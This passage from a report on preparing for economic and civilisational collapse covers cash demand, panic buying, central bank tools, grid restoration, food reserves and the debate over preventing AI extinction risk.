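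*Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank, covers four crises. It compares the flow of new banknotes or cash machine withdrawals with an estimate of what they would have been without the crisis, based on earlier years or on places the crisis hadn't reached.

| | What people feared or faced | What happened to demand for cash |
|---|---|---|
| **Pandemic, early 2020** | Lockdowns and general uncertainty | Daily net issue of euro notes averaged €616 million over 90 days, nearly double the expected €320 million |
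| **Invasion of Ukraine, 2022** | War and cyberattacks | In five nearby euro countries, net issue was 36% above the expected level for a month |
| **Blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025** | No power for up to about 22 hours | Withdrawals collapsed where machines had no power and jumped on Spanish islands that still had it |
| **Greek debt crisis, 2014–15** | Bank failure and a possible exit from the euro | Greeks took out about €11.2 billion more than expected over six months |

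During the blackout, card spending in shops in the affected areas fell by just over 40%. Cash became the only means of payment for many people, but those who had none could hardly get any. About 39% of Spaniards already kept some at home as a precaution. The study measures how much cash people wanted, so it can't show how much having it helped them. Cash is also useless at a shop that has closed because its lights and tills don't work.

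Spaniards needed enough notes to buy groceries for a day, whereas many Greeks were trying to protect their savings. If Greece had left the euro, notes at home would have kept their value while bank deposits were converted into a weaker currency. Faella and Zamora-Pérez report that the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest about €70 to €100 per person, or enough for roughly 72 hours, but these amounts are meant only for shopping. Life savings kept in banknotes could be stolen or burned, and inflation of 25% a year would cut what they buy by a fifth in the first year.

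### The panic buying of November 2026

American shoppers rushed to buy emergency supplies in the weeks around the email, flight and bank outages of November 2026. By 15 November, 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out, including one that cost about $7,000, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready*. The survival-gear seller Survival Frog said its sales had jumped by 450%, mostly to new customers. Shoppers also stocked up on propane, bottled water and camping gear, according to Mion (2026), in *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*.

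The rush began in late October, more than two weeks before Microsoft's email failed. By then people had heard of a month of cyberattacks, an urgent warning about the PHP flaw, Britain's new campaign, and reports that the Pentagon wanted its main bases to be able to run on their own for 90 days.

Much of this shopping didn't match the problem, because the outages stopped emails, flights and bank transfers without cutting off anyone's electricity at home. A second bank card and $100 in notes might have solved a bank customer's problem that week, whereas a generator would not have helped with payments. Share prices were also falling, and $7,000 would have covered more than two months of essentials for someone who lost their job. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the buying had helped push Costco's shares close to a record high.

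But sales figures don't record why each person bought something. A generator makes sense for someone who relies on electric medical equipment or lives where storms often cut the power. The surge may also have been smaller than the headlines suggest. Costco's American sales grew by 8.1% in the four weeks to 1 November, the same pace as before, though an analyst estimated growth of 11–12% for the last week of October and early November. Banknote figures show no obvious rush for cash up to 11 November, but they end before the bank outages.

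People who waited until mid-November had few generators left to choose from. Late buying can cause shortages of ordinary goods too. Suppose a shop sells each customer one day's food every day. If they all buy three extra days' worth on the same afternoon, the shop needs four times its usual stock that day. If they spread the extra purchases evenly over 12 weeks, it needs less than 4% more each day. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Access to food during a crisis* similarly advises preparing early to avoid having to buy everything at once.

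### When one preparation undermines another

Three days of food and water cost so little that almost any household with some savings can buy them and still keep an income reserve. Expensive preparations for the worst case, however, would cut into that reserve.

Suppose the person with $200,000 sells their shares and spends $150,000 on remote land with a well. If they then lose their job, they have $50,000 left and may find no buyer for the land during a crash. If a bank outage lasts a week, they will probably be at home near their work, hours away from the well. The land could be valuable in a lasting collapse, but only if they can reach it, grow food there and get on with the neighbours. Under the invented forecast from the previous section, they would be preparing for a 3% risk in a way that leaves them more exposed to a 20% one. The trade-off is smaller for someone who wants to live there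 anyway or can earn money from the land.

Paying off a mortgage early leaves less money for a cash reserve. An extra $20,000 repayment on a 5% loan saves about $1,000 a year in interest, but the next monthly payment usually stays the same, and the bank may refuse to lend the money back to someone without a job. Until the reserve is large enough, the $20,000 may be more useful in a bank deposit. Leaving a well-paid job to learn farming also gives up income that would help in many more futures than farming skills would.

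Skills and friendships involve less of a trade-off. First aid, basic repairs and growing vegetables are useful in ordinary years. If robots eventually do repairs cheaply, people may no longer be paid to fix pipes, but knowing how will still help when the robots have no power.

### What supplies can do in a lasting collapse

A civilisational collapse, as this report defines it, lasts for more than a year. For one year, a family of four would need about 4,400 litres of water just for drinking, which weighs over four tonnes. Food with 2,100 calories per person per day would take about 850 kilograms of dry rice, plus fuel to cook it, and nobody can stay healthy on rice alone. Some treatments can't simply be stored at home. Insulin has to stay cool and eventually expires, and a dialysis patient needs machines, clean water and trained staff several times a week.

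A large store of food also needs protection, because a house with food among hungry neighbours is an obvious target. One family can't guard it day and night for a year.

So a household's supplies can only help for a limited time. A week's food lets a family stay off the streets during the most confused days, wait for aid or decide to leave. Leaving is easier with passports, some foreign money and relatives elsewhere. During the siege of Sarajevo from 1992 to 1996, people queued for water at the city's brewery, which had its own spring, and depended on food from a United Nations airlift that ran for three and a half years, longer than an ordinary household's supplies would have lasted.

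Groups can do things that a single household can't, such as guarding a well, sharing a nurse or digging latrines. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, neighbours and relatives pulled out most of the people who were rescued from collapsed buildings, because they were already there. But a street or village can't make antibiotics or repair a power grid.

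## What should governments and central banks prepare for each outcome?

To prepare for an economic collapse, governments and central banks need ways to keep money moving: emergency loans, deposit guarantees, banks that can absorb losses, and taxes and benefits that still work if wages fall. To prepare for a civilisational collapse, they need physical reserves and staff who have practised working without their usual systems. Some cheap measures help with both. Some researchers argue that preventing dangerous AI should come first, because reserves would be useless if humans went extinct.

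### What a central bank can't create

A central bank can create $100 billion in seconds by adding it to banks' accounts, which can end a run on solvent banks. But it can't create wheat, electricity or working software. If the harvest fails, doubling the amount of money gives people twice as much to spend without adding any bread.

A central bank can still use new money to keep payments going while engineers repair damaged systems. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cut off communications at some New York banks, which then couldn't send payments that other banks were counting on. The US central bank, the Fed, lent over $45 billion the next day so that banks could keep paying one another. It could do this because most of the country's banks, power stations and shops were undamaged.

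### Emergency loans

A lender of last resort lends against collateral, which takes time to arrange. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank didn't test its ability to borrow from the Fed, and when depositors ran in March 2023, it couldn't move its assets fast enough to borrow against them. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed that banks register enough assets with the central bank in advance that their cash and what they could borrow would cover everything people could withdraw at short notice. Suppose people could withdraw $60 at short notice from a bank that holds $15 in cash. If the central bank lends 75 cents against each dollar of the bank's loans, the bank has to register $60 of loans to cover the remaining $45.

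Much of the danger now lies outside banks. Brunnermeier and Landau estimate that non-banks, such as insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, hold about half of the world's financial assets. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds (gilts) had to raise cash when gilt prices fell, so they sold gilts, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts and stopped the fall after buying £19 billion.

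The Bank of England has since set up a way to lend to such funds instead, the *Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility (CNRF)*, which opened for applications in January 2025. Insurers, pension funds and some related investment funds can use it to borrow against gilts for a short time if the gilt market stops working properly. They normally need to own at least £2 billion of gilts to qualify. The money disappears when the funds repay the loan, so lending is less likely than buying bonds to look like printing money for the government.

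This facility would do little about the losses in CitriniResearch's scenario, because a fund full of bad loans to software companies has few gilts to borrow against. Some pension funds are also unsure whether joining is worth the paperwork, according to *Pension funds hesitate over BoE’s buy-side repo facility*.

A central bank could lend to more kinds of fund against riskier collateral, but funds that expect a rescue have less reason to keep cash. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore want any such lending to come with supervision, conditions and enough of the owners' money to absorb losses. Adrian (2025), in *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks*, recommends that regulators collect better data on non-banks' borrowing and give investment funds more ways to slow withdrawals, so that the funds don't have to sell everything at once.

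### Guarantees and bank capital

Deposit guarantees cost little when they prevent a run, but someone has to cover the losses if the bank's loans are bad. In late 2025 the US deposit insurance fund held about $1.40 for every $100 it insured. That is enough for scattered failures, but if many large banks failed together, the guarantee would depend on the government's ability to borrow, as Ireland's did in 2008.

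Bank capital, the owners' money in a bank, reduces the chance that anyone needs the guarantee. A bank that makes $100 of loans with $92 of borrowed money and $8 of capital becomes insolvent if it loses more than $8. If a fifth of its loans fell to 58 cents on the dollar, as the Zendesk loan does in Citrini's scenario, it would lose $8.40 and fail, but it would survive the same loss if it had $12 of capital.

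More capital makes lending slightly more expensive. If shareholders want a return of 10% and depositors accept 3%, then for every $100 of loans, replacing $4 of deposits with capital costs the bank an extra $0.28 a year. The true cost is probably lower, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return.

In a severe downturn, banks with 22% of global banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier, according to the IMF's latest stress test (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Yet the United States has loosened its capital rules and the European Union is considering doing the same. Brunnermeier and Landau say this is because banks pay for capital every day, while its benefit is visible only in a crisis, which the capital may have prevented.

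### Debt that falls due later

Long-term debt delays the effect of higher interest rates. For a government that owes 120% of GDP, a rise of 3 percentage points adds 1.6% of GDP to the yearly interest bill if 45% of the debt falls due within two years, but only 0.5% if 15% does.

Governments have instead been borrowing for shorter terms to save on interest. According to Brunnermeier and Landau, nearly 45% of government debt in the OECD matures by 2027. Since 2023, OECD governments have also issued more short-term bills than fixed-rate bonds.

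Governments can insure against rising interest rates by issuing longer-term debt. At the end of 2025, thirty-year US bonds yielded about 0.6 percentage points more than ten-year ones, so moving debt worth 20% of GDP from ten to thirty years would have cost about 0.12% of GDP a year. That would be worth paying if AI pushed up interest rates before it raised growth, but wasted if rates fell. Longer debt would not help a government that spends far more than it collects in tax.

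### Income support without a job

Most unemployment insurance pays people who recently lost a regular job, usually for a limited time. It would do little for graduates who never find a first job or for people whose whole occupation disappears. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend support that depends less on employment and that governments can expand quickly.

How quickly a government can send people emergency payments depends on how well it has prepared. After the US Congress approved payments to most Americans in late March 2020, the tax authority sent more than 80 million within three weeks, mainly to people whose bank details it already had. Many others waited weeks for a cheque. State unemployment offices, some with decades-old computers, left many applicants waiting even longer. A government could keep an up-to-date list of residents and their bank accounts for a tiny fraction of the cost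 of the payments.

Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. Paying the same amount to 10 million people who had lost their work would cost $120 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, but officials would first have to identify them. One compromise is to pay everyone immediately and use the next year's taxes to take the money back from people whose income held up. The government would need to borrow a lot for a few months, which it could do only if lenders still trusted it.

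### Taxes that survive a fall in wages

If AI moves income from workers to owners, the government has to collect more from owners. Barhoumi and colleagues advise against a simple "robot tax", which would discourage useful investment. It would also be hard to define, since ordinary software such as spreadsheets also replaces workers. They prefer to tax individuals' income from capital. A company can move its profits to another country fairly easily, but a shareholder who lives in France has to leave France to avoid French tax on dividends.

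Countries have tried to limit the movement of profits with a 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies. More than 130 countries backed it in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so the tax now does much less to protect other countries' tax revenue from AI.

Raising taxes on capital can take years, so a legislature could decide in advance that they will rise automatically if labour's share of income falls by, say, 5 percentage points. It could repeal the rule later, but supporters of the increase would not need to win a vote during a crisis.

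### Would countries cooperate again?

In 2008, swap lines between central banks supplied dollars to banks outside the United States. The Fed gave the European Central Bank dollars in exchange for euros, and the European Central Bank lent the dollars to European banks. The European Central Bank later repaid the Fed with interest, at the original exchange rate, and would have taken the loss if a European bank had failed to repay. The Fed's swap lines reached about $580 billion in December 2008, and the Fed lost nothing on them.

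Brunnermeier and Landau think the response to another crisis could be much worse. They cite the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued that a stable world economy needs at least one country willing to keep its markets open and lend in a crisis. In their view, no country wants that role now, "the United States least of all". In October 2025, the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line, and President Trump said American generosity depended on the result of Argentina's election.

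The pandemic, however, is evidence that some international cooperation can survive trade conflict. In March 2020, after the United States and China had fought a trade war, the Fed opened swap lines with nine more central banks within days. It had a selfish reason, because foreign institutions that were short of dollars were selling US government bonds. That reason still exists, so swap lines would probably return in a crisis that threatened American markets. A truce on tariffs, or loans to countries that matter less to Washington, seems less likely.

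Brunnermeier and Landau suggest that willing countries agree on a framework for cooperation before the next crisis. These countries could promise not to raise tariffs on one another and could pool their dollar reserves. But only the Fed can create dollars, so the pool could run out. East Asian countries have had a $240 billion arrangement of this kind for over a decade and have never drawn on it.

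### Restarting a dead power grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout, engineers carry out a black start, beginning with a station that can start alone, often a hydroelectric plant or one with its own diesel generator. They use its power to start a larger station nearby. Then they reconnect customers in small blocks, since too much demand at once would make the grid fail again. Finally, they match the timing of neighbouring sections and join them.

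Spain and Portugal had to restore power after a blackout in April 2025. Hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco helped Spain restore nearly all supplies by the next morning. Recovery would take longer if neighbouring countries had also lost power or if attackers had damaged the control systems. Britain has ordered its grid operator to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within a day and all of it within five days.

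The US military tests its bases by switching off their power. The US Code requires each military department to hold at least five such exercises a year through 2032. In Defense One's *The Army wants its installations to be energy islands* (2025), an Army official says that after Hurricane Helene in 2024, two bases that had passed the test had power again within about an hour, while one that hadn't taken it needed days. Three bases are too few to prove that practice made the difference, since the storm may have damaged them unequally. But a test is cheap, and it can reveal a broken generator before an emergency.

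Electricity companies also need spare large transformers, because manufacturers build them to order and often take two years or more to deliver them. A single company may see little reason to pay for a spare it will probably never use, even though the whole region would benefit. Companies can share a stock of spares, or regulators can let them recover the cost through electricity bills.

### Working without computers

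In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and staff knew how to use them. A utility that removes manual controls to save money can no longer restore power this way.

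Organisations also need to keep copies of their software and records where an attacker can't reach them. In 2017, malware wiped nearly all the computers at the shipping company Maersk. One essential copy of its network directory survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there. Maersk used that copy to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days.

Payments need a fallback too. In an offline card payment, the shop's terminal accepts the card without contacting the bank and sends the transaction later. Someone has to cover the loss if the account is empty. If 5 million people each spent €50 a day this way for three days, and 2% of the money never arrived, the loss would be €15 million. A government could agree in advance to cover losses up to that amount on food, fuel and medicine. Finland has created a backup system of accounts for essential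 payments in case the banks' own systems fail.

### Bases that can run alone for 90 days

The US military has the most ambitious plan. Lin (2026), in *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid*, reports that officials are developing a requirement for every major base in the continental United States to keep essential operations running for at least 90 days without outside help. The requirement would cover electricity, water, fuel and communications. The wider plan includes reserves of spare parts and medical supplies, and officials also want at least two suppliers for whatever the military needs most.

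So far this is mostly an aim. A defence official said that fully meeting the goal at roughly 500 bases could take decades. The Pentagon has published no cost, but Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. At $100 billion, the average would be $200 million per base. The Army's $2.2 billion plan for small nuclear reactors at five bases belongs to a separate programme, according to *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages* (Skinner, 2026). The Army was still asking for much less elsewhere in June 2026, when it invited companies to build power plants that could sustain critical missions at seven bases for at least 14 days (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*).

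*What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling the initiative "the nation's insurance policy". It would protect the armed forces much better than the public, but many soldiers and civilian staff live in nearby towns and might soon stop coming to work if their own families had no water.

### Food after a global shock

Food reserves give a country time to find new suppliers or plant another crop. Switzerland requires importers to store three or four months' supply of staples such as sugar, rice and cooking oil. Consumers pay for this through slightly higher prices, which add up to well under 20 francs per resident a year.

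Nobody could stockpile enough food for a worldwide failure that lasted a year. Feeding everyone on rice alone for that long would take about 1.7 billion tonnes, over three times the world's yearly rice harvest. At $400 a tonne, the rice would cost nearly $700 billion before storage, and buying that much would drive up prices and leave poor people hungry now. The world's grain stocks cover about four months of normal use, and China holds at least half of them.

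The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small research charity, therefore studies how to produce food after a loss of sunlight, as in a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption, and after a loss of electricity and industry, which is closer to the effect of a worldwide cyberattack. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that crop yields would then fall by 15–37% in the first year if farmers rationed their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Once these ran out, yields would be 35–48% below normal.

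Losses on that scale need not cause mass starvation if people eat the crops that now go to animals, which consume about a third of the world's crop calories. But somebody would have to move the grain without the usual fuel, payments or computers. ALLFED's options for a loss of sunlight include growing seaweed in the tropics and converting paper mills to make sugar from wood. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), by Jehn and colleagues, estimated that seaweed production could reach the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of it directly because it contains so much iodine, and the rest would become animal feed or fuel.

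These are calculations, and nobody has tried such a rapid expansion. A government could find out what goes wrong by converting one factory or planting one large seaweed farm, which would cost far less than storing a year's food.

### A government that can still give orders

Laws should specify who takes charge if leaders die or lose contact, and which decisions local officials can make alone. The government also needs its records to tell who owns a house, who receives a pension and who is allowed to vote.

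In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean state data centre stopped more than 600 government systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup. Estonia, by contrast, keeps copies of its most important registers in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the data centre protections like those of an embassy.

### What helps with both, and what competes for money

| | In an economic collapse | In a civilisational collapse | Main cost |
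|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank capital and emergency loans** | Prevent many bank failures | Little use | Slightly more expensive loans |
| **Low public debt** | Leaves room to borrow for rescues and benefits | Lets the government buy supplies early on | Years of higher taxes or lower spending |
| **A list of residents and accounts** | Gets money to people quickly | Helps with rationing | Small, plus a risk to privacy |
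| **Offline payments** | Little use unless payments also fail | Keep shops trading for days or weeks | Some unpaid purchases |
| **Protected copies of records** | Preserve proof of ownership | Help the state to restart | Small |
| **Food reserves** | Help if a weak currency makes imports unaffordable | Feed people until they run out | Storage and spoilage |
| **Black-start plants and spare transformers** | Little use | Restore power sooner | Equipment that may never be needed |

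The cheapest measures that help in both outcomes are mostly administrative, such as keeping lists, copying records, and rehearsing who does what. Governments have little reason to delay these. The hard choices concern expensive measures that help in only one outcome. For example, the United States might be able to make its military bases independent for $100 billion. Using that money to pay down federal debt instead would reduce the debt by about 0.3% of GDP, which would barely affect the risk of a debt crisis. A small country with high interest rates has less room to pay for resilience while keeping its public finances sound.

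Cutting debt too quickly can also backfire. Deep spending cuts have coincided with unrest in Europe, and they may remove the engineers and nurses a government would need in an emergency. But waiting for a crisis is risky too. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave governments much less able to support their economies than in past shocks.

### Should prevention come first?

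The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that every other kind of resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He expects AI to surpass people at everything within about five years and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. In his view, only an international ban on developing more powerful AI would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, makes an economic argument for prevention in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He thinks even a small probability of extinction deserves attention because nobody could rebuild afterwards. He cites a model by the economist Charles Jones that justifies spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk in some cases, and over 8% in its main case, even if future generations are given no weight.

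The figures are so large because people already pay a lot to avoid small risks of death. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over a decade, that is $10,000 a year, or about 11% of American output per person. But this assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth about 1% of output.

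Leigh also thinks politics favours rescue over prevention, because voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) supports this. It found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The same bias discourages food reserves and black-start drills, so it is as much a reason to prepare for recoverable disasters as to prevent extinction.

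The main reply to Krueger is that recoverable disasters are more likely and could make extinction harder to prevent. The experts surveyed in mid-2026 thought smaller AI disasters far more likely than ones that kill a tenth of humanity. A ban on powerful AI would need inspectors, reliable intelligence and governments that keep their promises, and countries in a depression or a long blackout might have none of these.

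How much preventing an economic collapse would reduce the risk of extinction depends on how far a collapse would raise that risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of an economic collapse, and that the risk of extinction is 5% without one and 8% after one. The overall risk is then 5.6%. Halving the chance of collapse lowers it to 5.3%, while safety work that cuts the risk by a fifth in either case lowers it to 4.5%. The two measures would be about equally useful only if a collapse raised the risk of extinction to around 20%. A crash could also reduce the risk for a while by leaving AI companies with less money to build stronger systems.

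Prevention and preparation also use different resources. A ban takes a great deal of diplomacy but little public money, whereas buying transformers and grain mainly takes money. Leigh's idea of "survival capital" covers some of both, because it includes monitoring and international agreements as well as redundancy.

A ban on AI development could cause a financial crash, because AI companies would still owe money for data centres and chips they no longer needed. Their lenders could suffer heavy losses within days of an announcement. A government that might have to impose a ban should therefore prepare emergency loans and income support in advance. Otherwise, it might wait too long to act because it fears a crash.
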